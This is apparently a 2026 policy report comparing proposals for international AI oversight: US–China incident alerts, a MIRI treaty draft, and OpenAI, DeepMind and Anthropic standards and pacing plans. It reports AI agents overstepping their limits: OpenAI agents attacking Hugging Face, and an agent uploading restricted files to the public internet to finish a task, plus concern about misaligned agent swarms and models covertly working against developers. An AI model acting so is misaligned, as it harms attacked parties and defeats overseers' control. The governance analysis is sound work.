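Governments may also learn of an incident from its victim, their intelligence agencies or the press, but these sources may not know whose model was involved. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to OpenAI's technical report, published in August, the company discovered on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible, a week after the attack ended and four days after Hugging Face disclosed it. If the victim had been Chinese, the US government could have learned of the attack from China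 before it knew that an American company was involved. Even under a strict reporting duty, OpenAI could not have reported the attack sooner unless it had also monitored its agents better.

A developer might also hesitate to report an incident because the report could be used against it. Bessent said that OpenAI's management, rather than "a bunch of agents", was responsible for the Hugging Face incident, and that AI developers should be liable for what their systems do. A company reporting to the government would be giving evidence of its own fault to officials who want to hold it responsible. It might still report, since concealment could look worse later, but its lawyers would probably want to know how the government could use the report. A duty to report by a deadline would help, because the company would no longer have to justify the decision to report. A rule limiting the report's use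 in court would also help, although it would make it harder for victims to recover their losses.

### Agreements among other countries

On 21 September, the day after Bessent's talks with He, about 20 countries issued a statement on AI control. The United States and China did not join, so the statement does not directly bind the many frontier developers based there. The countries that issued it could still set conditions for selling AI in their own markets, as the EU has done, or ask companies for voluntary commitments.

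The British government has since proposed a broader agreement. Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee on 30 November that he wanted G20 leaders to agree a "Manchester Compact" when they meet in the city on 27 and 28 November 2027. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* lists its four elements: humans should stay in control of AI systems and be able to identify problems and intervene; developers should have to be transparent about risks and report incidents; independent experts should be able to assess how well companies manage those risks; and AI should benefit the public, for instance through science and medicine.

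The second and third elements would go further than the Seoul commitments. Independent experts would have a definite role, but it is not yet clear whether they would need access to the model or could work from the company's documents. It is also unclear who would receive the incident reports. A company would have much less to fear from a confidential report to its home government than from one that every G20 member, including both the United States and China, could read.

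Burnham has asked AI companies to be transparent in the meantime and has offered them help from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in evaluating their models independently. AISI is also expected to publish proposed international technical standards for discussion before the Miami summit. These standards could be the more useful part of the plan, because governments can't compare companies' reports unless the companies measure the same things.

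Burnham gave two main reasons for acting soon. The first was that AISI had written to him that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, though it was highly uncertain about this. AISI also found no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. The second reason was a rise in cyberattacks. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined, and Burnham said there was evidence that AI had assisted an attack on the work and pensions ministry.

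AISI's warning supports disclosure duties more directly than the cyberattacks do. If researchers do not know whether safety techniques will keep working, outsiders need to see the test results. A duty to report incidents would cover only misuse that the developer could detect, and criminals may be running a model on their own computers, where its developer cannot see them.

Burnham acknowledged that the world could not wait until November 2027. His government still intends to seek international agreement before introducing a dedicated AI law at home, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Companies might then avoid complying first with a British rule and later with a different international one, but for everyone else, the slowest large government could delay the domestic rule too.

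The compact's prospects depend heavily on Washington. Politico's reporting, retold in Enikos.gr's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, describes a British government caught between an American administration that resists international regulation and increasingly grim warnings from AI companies. Few people know what form the compact would take. One senior figure familiar with the discussions compared the approach to a "coalition of the willing", in which countries ready to act do so together. The report predicted that Britain would make no substantial move in Miami, where it formally takes over the G20 presidency, and would begin private talks instead.

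### The draft agreement on superintelligence

The most demanding proposal is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025), written by four members of the technical governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research organisation. It sets out a treaty to stop anyone from building AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks until it can be done safely. They thought reaching that point might take decades, and wrote that the political will for such an agreement did not yet exist.

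The United States and China would lead the coalition through an executive council, with a technical body to coordinate the restrictions and checks. The coalition would try to bring in almost every other country. The proposal estimates that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the two countries paused together without enforcing the rules elsewhere, the next competitor might take a couple of years to catch up.

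#### Training limits

The draft has two thresholds for training compute. A company would need approval for any new training run above 10²² FLOP, and the coalition would monitor the run. Above 10²⁴ FLOP, new training would be illegal. Both limits are low compared with those in the EU's rules, which apply to models on the EU market:

| Training compute (FLOP) | Draft agreement | EU rules |
|---|---|---|
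| Below 10²² | No approval or monitoring | Usually no duties for general-purpose models |
| 10²² to 10²³ | Approval and monitoring | Usually no duties for general-purpose models |
| 10²³ to 10²⁴ | Approval and monitoring | Documentation, copyright policy and a public summary of training content |
| 10²⁴ to 10²⁵ | Prohibited | Documentation, copyright policy and a public summary of training content |
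| Above 10²⁵ | Prohibited | The same duties, plus notification, risk assessment, security and incident reports |

The draft would ban training at a tenth of the scale at which EU law presumes a model to pose systemic risk. Scher and colleagues used two models for comparison, DeepSeek-R1 from China and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, which took roughly 4 × 10²⁴ and 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. A company could not train a new model on that scale, though the draft would preserve access to current, safe AI applications.

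The proposal sets low limits because nobody knows how much compute would produce a dangerous model, and it considers limits that are too high far worse than limits that are too low. Better algorithms and data also produce more capable models from the same amount of compute, so a model trained at the limit several years from now might be much more capable than one trained at it today. The coalition could therefore change the limits, and a company's lawful project might become unlawful before the company had recovered its investment.

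#### Declaring and inspecting chips

To enforce the limits, the coalition would locate existing AI chips, track new ones as they left the factory and monitor how their owners used them. Companies would have to file reports, which governments would compare with supply-chain records, power consumption, intelligence and whistleblower tips. A party could also demand a challenge inspection of a site it found suspicious.

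Any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, would have to be kept in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the duty would extend well beyond frontier developers to universities, banks and smaller technology firms that own a few servers.

An H100 running at about half its maximum speed in low-precision arithmetic performs around 10¹⁵ operations per second, so 16 of them, the largest cluster allowed without monitoring, perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶. By this rough calculation, they would reach the lower threshold, above which a run needs approval, in about a week, and the upper threshold, above which runs are banned outright, in about two years. The coalition might therefore miss a run that needed approval, but such a cluster would be a very slow way to break the ban. A determined company could try to link many small clusters together,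 which is one reason for the coalition to look for undeclared chips as well as large buildings.

In monitored facilities, inspectors would first check whether the chips were training new models or running existing ones. Initially, they would have ongoing physical access. The coalition would also work on tamper-resistant mechanisms inside the chips, which could allow more kinds of safe use with fewer inspections. This arrangement would be far more intrusive than the EU's system, which normally starts with a written request.

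#### Research, employees and secrets

The draft would also restrict research that contributes to frontier AI or makes the agreement harder to verify, because companies could still improve their algorithms if only compute were limited. Some machine-learning work that companies now treat as ordinary product development could become illegal. It would be hard to decide which research to restrict, because a method that makes a model cheaper to train might help a hospital as much as it helps a frontier developer.

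Research is easier to hide than a data centre, so the draft would check it partly through interviews and whistleblowers. Non-disclosure contracts would restrict what these people could say about their work. Governments would therefore have to void such contracts, at least for reports to the coalition, and protect employees from dismissal or lawsuits. Otherwise a company could comply with an interview request while its staff refused to answer on their lawyers' advice.

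The same interviews could expose legitimate secrets. An employee explaining why a project is lawful may have to describe how the company's algorithm works, and an inspector from a rival country may recognize its value. Scher and colleagues acknowledged that verification could leak sensitive information. Requiring inspectors to protect commercial secrets would reduce the risk, provided that a company could find out who leaked something and obtain a remedy.

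The paper also listed other drawbacks: the agreement would forgo some useful AI capabilities, give up the American lead, impose losses on industry and financial markets, and create some new opportunities for authoritarian abuse. It argued that these were worth accepting because developers were not on track to make superintelligence safe before building it, and because even a 10% chance of human extinction was unacceptable. Someone who thinks the risk is much smaller, or that developers will solve the problem as they go, would have little reason to accept the inspections. The paper pointed out that a halt would also reduce other dangers, including mass unemployment and the misuse of powerful models, so a government could support it for those reasons instead.

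They believed the plan would have been technically sufficient if implemented in 2025, but warned that advances in AI could weaken it. Companies may find ways to build dangerous models with less compute or less specialised chips, and inspectors of large data centres would then learn less about what anyone was building.

### What Washington and Beijing might accept

Trump publicly rejected AI guardrails even while his officials were discussing them with China in September (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*). After Shenzhen, he said he was open to "reasonable" regulation, but "not if it's going to destroy trillions of dollars of value" (Frudd, 2026, *Bessent*). His administration now seems willing to negotiate limited safety rules with China while still resisting broader international regulation.

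That leaves room for incident alerts and perhaps common testing methods, but very little for the MIRI draft, which predicted losses for industry and markets. Bessent has also said that the United States must stay ahead in AI because its own laboratories offer the best defence against attacks that use Chinese models. A ban on training more capable models would take away that advantage.

Bessent said the laboratories "can slow down anytime they want to", and he wants them held liable when their agents cause harm. Liability gives a company a reason to prevent incidents, but it does not by itself require the company to tell the government about them. If Washington relies on liability alone, it may punish a developer after a foreign victim complains, yet have had no information to send through the channel when a warning would have been useful.

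China's public position is easier to reconcile with international cooperation, but vague. Xi's call for coordination and human control could support anything from an occasional meeting to a treaty with inspectors. He did not say which information Chinese developers should provide or whether foreigners could check it. Roytburg noted that Beijing has also been courting other countries with open-source AI. This gives it a commercial interest in rules that let Chinese companies keep releasing their models.

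Chips may be the hardest subject for the two governments to agree on. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, and China's foreign and commerce ministries objected. The MIRI draft would require both governments to disclose where their chips are and let others monitor them. The United States currently restricts China's access to chips to limit what it can build, so a Chinese company that declared its stock to an international body would also show Washington where those restrictions had failed.

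## OpenAI and Google DeepMind: common standards led by the United States

The incident channel between Washington and Beijing still has no agreed definition of a serious incident. On 21 September 2026, the day after Bessent proposed the alert system to Chinese officials, OpenAI suggested how governments could write one in *Building standards for the next phase of AI*. It asked the United States to lead other countries in developing technical standards for frontier models. Developers everywhere would measure their models and report incidents in the same way, and each government would decide how much of this to require by law. Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, also wants the United States to lead, but he would start with an American body that reviews models before release.

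### Why OpenAI wants common standards

OpenAI argued that common standards would prevent fragmented national rules, solve collective-action problems and make up for uneven technical capacity, according to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*.

Fragmented rules cost companies money, since each country may want a different report on the same model. Regroup Playbook's *Look to the Skies* cites a warning from the International Chamber of Commerce that a patchwork of national AI standards is already making business more expensive. Governments also receive reports they cannot compare. For example, if an American developer reports that its model solved 30% of a set of hacking problems with one attempt at each, and a Japanese developer reports 50% with ten attempts at each, the figures do not show which model is more dangerous.

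To make such results comparable, OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* says outside assessors should disclose the system they tested, the tools and testing software it had, how they drew out its abilities, what resources were available, and how they checked the results. OpenAI also helped found the Appia Foundation, which is meant to turn international standards into criteria that outside assessors can check.

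The collective-action problem is that a developer may lose customers by admitting a failure that its competitors would hide. If all developers had to report the same kinds of failure, honest ones would be at less of a disadvantage, as long as someone caught those that didn't report. Common testing methods would also help governments that cannot test a frontier model themselves. Kenya, for example, could rely on a British test because its officials would know what the British testers had done.

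OpenAI also appealed to American self-interest. Mint's *OpenAI seeks US-led framework for global frontier AI standards* quotes its warning that leading now would determine "whether the United States shapes the global AI framework" or watches a fragmented system form around it. OpenAI said that American leadership would also determine whether AI strengthens the existing networks of the United States and its allies. This argument may persuade the Trump administration, but it could put off governments that do not want American influence to grow. OpenAI answers that the standards should not favour any particular country, company or business model.

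### The proposal of 21 September

The proposal focuses on recursive self-improvement (RSI), OpenAI's term for AI systems taking on more of the work of developing their successors. OpenAI wrote that fully autonomous RSI is not happening today and that nobody should pursue it until it is safe. It fears that people could lose practical control of research they no longer understand. It described the Hugging Face attack as a preview of such risks, though not a direct result of RSI.

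According to *OpenAI wants the US to lead global AI standards* (Constantin, 2026), the standards could require developers to measure progress towards recursive self-improvement, including how much research AI systems do autonomously inside the company. Without a shared measure, one developer might count the code its agents write while another counts the experiments its agents finish without help. The standards could also identify the automated research that should trigger immediate human review, and set out how developers classify, track and report incidents.

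OpenAI wants common levels for ranking the severity of incidents and common thresholds for when developers report them. Two incidents at OpenAI show how hard the thresholds would be to set. In April 2026, a group of agents was supposed to complete a workbook using only local files. When they had trouble sharing the files, one agent uploaded them to the public internet and sent the others a link, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Most governments would want to hear about the break-in immediately. The upload seems to have done far less harm, but other developers might want to know about it because it showed an agent ignoring a restriction to finish its task.

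Curi (2026) reported in *Ahead of Sam Altman's UN address, OpenAI proposes new ways to track AI misalignment risks* that an OpenAI official said the standards should cover incidents in test settings as well as in the real world. Including test incidents would help fill the gap EU law leaves before a model reaches the market. It would also give the US–China channel a starting point for deciding which near misses should trigger an alert.

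OpenAI also called for secure channels for governments and critical infrastructure operators to exchange information about new vulnerabilities and national-security risks, NDTV Profit reported. If a model found a flaw in an electricity company's control software, the company could then learn of it before criminals did. If the channel connected only the US and Chinese governments, the company would depend on one of them to pass on the warning.

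For the technical work, OpenAI would use the existing network of AI safety institutes, with the American institute (CAISI) and national industry bodies running the standard-setting. Constantin lists institutes in Australia, Canada, France, Germany, India, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United Kingdom, but none in China. A standard written without China may not bring in reports from Chinese developers.

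One solution is to use different groups for different standards, as *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) recommended. One group consists of the governments that signed the Seoul Declaration, and another includes both the United States and China. The two countries might agree on severity levels, for instance, while only allies share the details of tests for biological weapons.

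OpenAI wrote that its proposed standards "would not be licenses, mandatory prerelease review, or approval requirements for AI models", and that each country could choose to write them into its law, adapt them or leave them out. For example, Japan could fine a developer for failing to report a severe incident, while Kenya could issue the same severity levels as guidance, and developers would use the same definitions in both countries. However, developers would have no legal duty to report under a standard that no government had adopted.

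### Mandatory rules in the United States

Twelve days earlier, OpenAI had asked for much firmer rules in the United States. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, called on Congress to pass mandatory national regulation before it adjourned (Lehane, 2026).

| | Essay of 9 September | Proposal of 21 September |
|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Mandatory under US law | None until a government adopts the standards |
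| Who would have duties | The few well-resourced laboratories that develop the most capable systems | Frontier developers, as far as national law requires |
| Incidents | Written notice to victims of certain break-ins, and federal reports of other serious incidents | Common severity levels and reporting thresholds |
| Outside testing | Common testing and independent-assessment requirements | Common measurements, without mandatory review before release |

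Lehane's most specific disclosure duty covers break-ins by a model during development or evaluation. If the model gets past another organisation's security without permission and materially accesses, alters or destroys protected systems or confidential information, the developer should promptly notify the victim in writing. The duty would not cover failed break-ins. In the earlier example, the developer would have to tell the French software firm, which none of the six existing instruments requires. Congress would have to specify that the duty covers foreign victims, and "prompt" would need a deadline. OpenAI supports federal reporting of other serious incidents but had not decided which ones.

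The two plans are compatible if the international standard provides the definitions and national law imposes the obligation. For example, countries could agree on what counts as a level-three incident, and Congress could then require American developers to report one within five days or pay a fine. Lehane argued that the United States needs credible standards at home before it can lead abroad. American officials would find it hard to ask Japan to require incident reports if reporting were voluntary for American developers.

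OpenAI's proposals would give the federal government more power over American states than any international body would have over countries. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic governance of frontier AI: a markup* says OpenAI's earlier federal blueprint would write recent state AI laws into federal law and then override the states. Internationally, each country could keep its own rules, so companies might still face some of the fragmentation OpenAI wants to avoid.

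The plans are harder to reconcile on outside testing. OpenAI wants US law to require independent assessments, and Engadget's *OpenAI will let the US government review its AI models before release* reported that the company agreed to let American regulators assess its models before release under a voluntary presidential order. Yet OpenAI ruled out mandatory pre-release review as part of the international standards. It may trust its home government more with sensitive information. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* cites the US government's classified intelligence, secure computing and expertise in weapons defence. Those are reasonable grounds for testing in the United States, but other countries would then depend on American officials to share their findings.

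Lehane also wanted compatible international approaches to deciding when development should slow or stop. The measurements in the September proposal could inform that decision, but someone would still have to choose the level at which a developer must stop. OpenAI promised concrete proposals on pacing in a separate blueprint, *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*.

### Altman's forum

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had already called for an American-led international forum of government representatives, independent technical experts and others in the *Financial Times* on 1 July 2026. According to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026), the forum would set accepted standards, analyse capabilities and risks impartially, and make AI "available to nations and companies that participate and follow the rules". That condition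 would put pressure on those that did not want to take part. Altman said the forum could also govern the laboratories and guard against commercial pressure to race unsafely.

Axios' *Behind the Curtain* describes the forum as certifying countries, companies and safety standards, with access to frontier models and markets as the reward. A country that wanted an advanced model to defend its power grid might first have to require its own developers to report incidents. The promise of access would give countries without a frontier developer a reason to join, which technical standards alone may not.

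The reward is valuable only while participants have better models than everyone else, and Lehane expects models from around the world, including open ones, to approach the capabilities of today's best models. A country that has downloaded an open model's weights can keep running the model whatever the forum decides. Withholding a defensive model could also backfire, because an attack that starts in one poorly defended country can spread to others.

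Governments would also have to trust Washington not to withdraw access for unrelated reasons. In June 2026, a US Commerce Department order restricting foreign access briefly forced Anthropic to pull its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. SiliconANGLE reported that Anthropic had restored Fable 5 by early July. The order showed that the United States can use access as leverage, but a government that had just lost access to a model might prefer to build its own.

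### The comparison with the IAEA

Altman compared his forum to the bodies that set aviation safety rules and financial standards, and to the International Atomic Energy Agency. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) observed that people who propose institutions for AI often borrow such models without examining in detail whether they fit.

The nuclear comparison is most apt for the reward for joining. *Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) recalls President Eisenhower's 1953 "Atoms for Peace" speech, which proposed using the American lead in nuclear technology to promote peaceful uses while limiting the dangers. The IAEA followed in 1957. Altman's forum would similarly offer useful technology to those who accept rules about it.

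But the IAEA also inspects. States without nuclear weapons that have joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty must declare their nuclear material, and inspectors compare those declarations with what they find in the plants. This would be difficult for AI because, as SiliconANGLE noted, frontier developers train models inside data centres that outsiders can barely see into. An inspector walking through one could not tell by looking at the racks of chips whether they were training a new model or answering customers' questions. OpenAI's September standards would make false reports easier to recognise by giving the figures common definitions, but a developer could still invent the figures.

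Nuclear inspection duties also vary by country. The five states that the treaty recognises as nuclear powers, including the United States and China, do not have to open all their nuclear facilities to the IAEA. If an AI body copied that exemption, its inspections would leave out the two countries where many frontier developers are based.

OpenAI's September proposal is closer to a less well-known part of the IAEA's work. With an OECD agency, the IAEA developed a seven-level scale for nuclear events, from minor anomalies to major accidents such as Chernobyl. National authorities rate their own events, and the scale has no role in licensing. It gives the public and other governments a common way to understand how serious an event is, much as OpenAI's severity levels would.

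For the standards as a whole, aviation may be a better model. *Look to the Skies* argued that AI is already part of daily life, as flying is, whereas governments restricted access to nuclear technology from the start. In September, OpenAI cited aviation as a field in which countries share technical standards without giving up national authority. But national aviation authorities certify aircraft before they carry passengers, and common rules work partly because each country can refuse an aircraft that does not meet them. OpenAI's international standards would leave that kind of approval entirely to national law.

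### Altman at the Security Council

Altman argued for cooperation at the UN Security Council on 23 September. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down*, he said that no level of catastrophic risk from AI is acceptable and called for global standards. He also said that the industry must not accept too much risk merely because the benefits seem too important to delay.

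Altman's two main worries were that people could lose control of AI and that too few people could control it. Mediafax's *Sam Altman avertizează la ONU asupra riscurilor AI* reports him as saying that safety techniques must advance at least as fast as the models' capabilities. He reminded the council that rival countries that dislike one another have cooperated before when a powerful technology appeared. Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026) quotes him as saying that "the most important decisions cannot be made by labs in San Francisco alone".

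Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI, Anthropic chiefs warn UN against unilateral AI control* reported that Altman also said no person, company or country should use the most powerful models to impose its worldview on others. That is hard to reconcile with a forum that the United States leads and in which access depends on following the rules. This criticism applies less to the September proposal because every government could decline the standards, though a small country that depends on American models might not feel free to do so.

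That week, Trump said the United States "totally rejects" any "globalist scheme" to control AI, according to The Journal's *‘We will slow down as much as necessary’*, and his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told governments to build their own expertise and cooperate by sharing best practices. This administration would probably not lead much beyond standards that each country adopts voluntarily. OpenAI has a more ambitious longer-term goal, writing in *Built for broad benefit* that it believes there should ultimately be an international organisation to help coordinate leading AI efforts and reduce catastrophic risk.

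### Hassabis's standards body

Hassabis published his plan on 14 July, about two weeks after Altman's. His model is FINRA, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private organisation that regulates American brokers under federal supervision. The AI industry would fund the new body and the federal government would oversee it, Axios reported. Developers would at first submit their models voluntarily for review before release. Those reviews could later become a condition of market access. (Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted a federal agency that could block a release from the start.)

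Testers who understand frontier models are expensive, and industry funding would let the body pay them without waiting for Congress. Starting with voluntary reviews would let the testers find out which tests are useful before a failed test could keep a product off the market. But while reviews are voluntary, a developer with a worrying model could skip them.

If the reviews became mandatory, they would also cover developers outside the United States. Mistral AI in France, for example, might have to submit an unreleased model to a body that its largest competitors help to fund. It would want to know who could see the model and the results, and whether a competitor's former employees could work as reviewers. Federal oversight might reassure an American company, but a foreign company could also worry about the US government.

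At the G7 summit in France in June, Hassabis asked for the body to be led by the US but to work closely with "the international democratic community", according to Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026). Allied institutes could in principle accept its reviews or contribute their own tests. China would presumably not belong to that community, so Chinese models would still need a separate arrangement.

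Two of Hassabis's competitors, Altman and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, soon praised his plan. On 15 September, OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, and the three companies were exploring a self-regulatory organisation modelled on FINRA, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Six days earlier, Lehane had written that industry standards would complement mandatory federal rules, not replace them.

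### Would the companies write their own rules?

Brookings published its critique on 1 July, in response to what the executives had said at the G7 summit. It urged governments to accept the offer of common standards on two conditions: governments and civil society must take part in writing them, and the result must be enforceable. Otherwise, it warned, "the outcome is only a suggestion, not a standard". It thought companies would prefer purely technical standards, which would solve the problem of conflicting national rules while only appearing to hold anyone accountable. (Google is a donor to Brookings, which says its donors do not influence its findings.)

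Brookings draws its precedents from finance. Countries that fail to meet the standards of the Financial Action Task Force, which combats money laundering, risk being blacklisted. National regulators enforce the Basel III rules on how much capital banks must hold. Basel resembles OpenAI's design because countries agree on a standard and then apply it through their own authorities. But central banks and banking supervisors write the Basel rules, whereas OpenAI would let industry bodies help set the standards.

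Axios reported a related fear that complex rules would entrench the biggest developers. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts to get through a certification process, but a start-up may not. Lehane replied that the rules should apply only to the few frontier laboratories and exempt start-ups and small developers. That would protect most small companies, though one that grew into a frontier developer would have to follow rules that its competitors had helped to write.

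Lehane answered the broader charge of self-regulation by pointing out that the laboratories already set most of their own rules. Public standards with independent verification would give them less power than they have now. OpenAI also wants the standard-setters to consult developers of open and closed models, independent experts and academics. Consultation is weaker than the direct participation that Brookings wanted for civil society, and the list omits organisations that AI agents might attack.

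The companies have to be involved, because their engineers know the most about how frontier models fail. The danger is greatest when they help decide which failures to report. A threshold that required measurable damage might exclude the April upload, for example. Companies could supply evidence and help design the tests while officials alone set the threshold. OpenAI's proposal would let each government do this, but if those governments chose different thresholds, developers would again face the fragmented rules that OpenAI wants to end.

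## Anthropic and laboratory employees: an agreement on pace that can be checked

OpenAI wants common standards so that governments can compare what developers report. Anthropic and many of its competitors' employees also want disclosure because they think AI development may have to slow down, and that no company or country will slow down unless it can see that the others have. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a three-step plan on 12 September 2026 that starts by putting outside evaluators inside every frontier developer. On 30 November he added an outline for legislation.

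Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the problem in its title. Suppose two developers both want to spend three months on safety work before training their next models. If only one waits, it loses customers to the other and the world is hardly safer, so both carry on. Promising to wait does not help much, because neither can tell from outside what the other is training. If independent evaluators could see what both were doing, each could wait, knowing it would hear about a breach and could then resume training.

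Anthropic used to ask for less. Around the Paris summit of February 2025, it wanted governments to enforce transparency about companies' safety plans. In January 2026 it still considered transparency legislation the right place to start, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Outsiders can learn from a published safety plan what a company intends to do about a dangerous model, but they learn very little about how soon the company will have one.

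### The employees' letter

Employees of the frontier developers made the case for pacing before Amodei did. On 28 July 2026 they published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to back international work on "technical and governance tools" for controlling how fast AI development is automated. The letter launched with 1,134 signatures from employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. The count soon passed 1,300. Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, noted that the signatories included Amodei, his co-founder Jack Clark, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Ilya Sutskever of Safe Superintelligence.

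People signed as individuals, so their signatures don't commit their employers. Still, the signatures of a chief executive and a chief scientist come close to a company's endorsement, and Amodei later used the letter's title to name his own goal. The day after the letter appeared, Altman said he had discussed the "need" to slow down, Axios reported.

The signatories wrote that industry, government and society "may need the option to buy time" (quoted in Reece, 2026), but they did not ask for a pause. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, took this as a request to prepare mechanisms for later use, and endorsed it. Fortune (2026) found the wording careful and slightly vague, and suggested that the regulatory climate might explain it, since Washington had recently delayed models from both Anthropic and OpenAI. The vagueness also made the letter easier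 to sign, because people who want to slow down now and people who only want the option to do so could both agree with it.

The "tools" would require more disclosure than any existing agreement does. A government that wanted to pace automated research would have to know how much research AI systems do inside each company, how much computing power they use for it, and how quickly the resulting models improve. Most of that concerns models the public has never seen. IFP, the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, took up the letter's request with two recommendations on international cooperation. The United States should use its AI dialogue with China to write joint guidelines on rapid capability growth and prepare verification measures, and countries with national AI institutes should build the technical capacity for verification together. (Whether such checks can work without exposing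 secrets is a separate problem.)

### Amodei's reasons for slowing down

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since roughly the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. The second was OpenAI's Hugging Face incident, in which agents attacked targets unrelated to their task. Amodei worried that within six to twelve months a similarly misaligned but more capable swarm could take over the internet with a persistent botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

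He thought that proposals for a slowdown made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time could not deceive anyone or act coherently in the world, so researchers could learn little about those dangers from them. Today's models can do both. He argued that if a slowdown gave researchers an extra year or two before models reached critical capabilities, they could use the time to greatly reduce the risk. He wanted companies to take long enough to align and safeguard each model, and outsiders to confirm that they had, but he did not want training to stop.

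The plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order. First, each frontier developer would admit embedded evaluators. Second, developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else.

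### Evaluators inside Anthropic

Amodei asked for evaluators to have "ongoing, employee-like access" so that they could verify whether a company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine how it trains its models as well as the finished products. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes him as saying they could check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether a company does what it claims. The evaluators would learn far more than a regulator does from a written report, and the public would receive their conclusions.

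On 15 October, Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company computers, office space and access to internal tools roughly equal to that of its own risk-assessment teams. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reported that Anthropic's staff may share information with them as they would with a colleague, except for customer data, legally privileged material and the architecture of its models. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reported that Anthropic fears leaks of the architecture because evaluators may also work for other companies, but that it says it will generally try to share details when an assessment really needs them. The six cannot share what they learn even with METR colleagues who work with Anthropic on other projects.

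METR can publish its findings on risks, incidents and company practices without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can require redactions in narrow categories that it defined in advance, and METR can tell the public whether it thinks they were justified. Evaluators at two lower levels get less:

| Level | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| First (SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit) | Narrow investigations | Needs Anthropic's approval |
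| Second | More information | No approval needed, but Anthropic can require redactions, which the evaluator may dispute publicly |
| Third (METR) | Similar to an employee's | Similar to the second level |

These terms were apparently hard to agree on. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* carried a Reuters report that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared for their trade secrets. A person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had since become more open. Trade secrets are a difficulty for evaluators because a company's most valuable ones may also be evidence of how risky its model is.

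METR reported that Anthropic's progress in capabilities had nearly doubled over the past year, mostly because the company used its own AI, but Anthropic withheld much of the evidence for commercial reasons. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* attributes this account to TechCrunch. OpenAI can read this independent estimate of its competitor's speed but cannot check the calculation, so whether it would slow down on that basis depends on how far it trusts METR.

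According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites*, METR takes no money from AI companies, which should help its independence. Anthropic compares the arrangement to banking supervision, in which regulators place examiners inside the largest banks, but admits that the comparison is imperfect. One large difference is that Anthropic chose METR, while a bank cannot choose its regulator.

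Six people may also be too few. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. Krell still preferred the arrangement to none, but expected the team to spend most of its capacity keeping up with internal documents, leaving some things unreviewed. These gaps matter more for pace than for most safety questions, because a sample of test results can be enough to show that a model is dangerous, but evaluators can confirm that a company has stopped doing something only if they know about every place where it could be doing it.

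### How far other companies have matched it

Altman endorsed pacing on the day Amodei's essay appeared and promised that OpenAI would also give evaluators employee-like access. On 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI named four organisations that would assess its models. They will see some of the resources that OpenAI's researchers use, including source code, training data, monitoring systems and checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved during training.

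| Assessor | What it will examine | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months; OpenAI chooses which staff they may interview freely |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, and the company's monitoring | A narrower scope than METR had proposed |
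| Transluce | OpenAI's internal alignment tests | Six weeks; only models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's own researchers |

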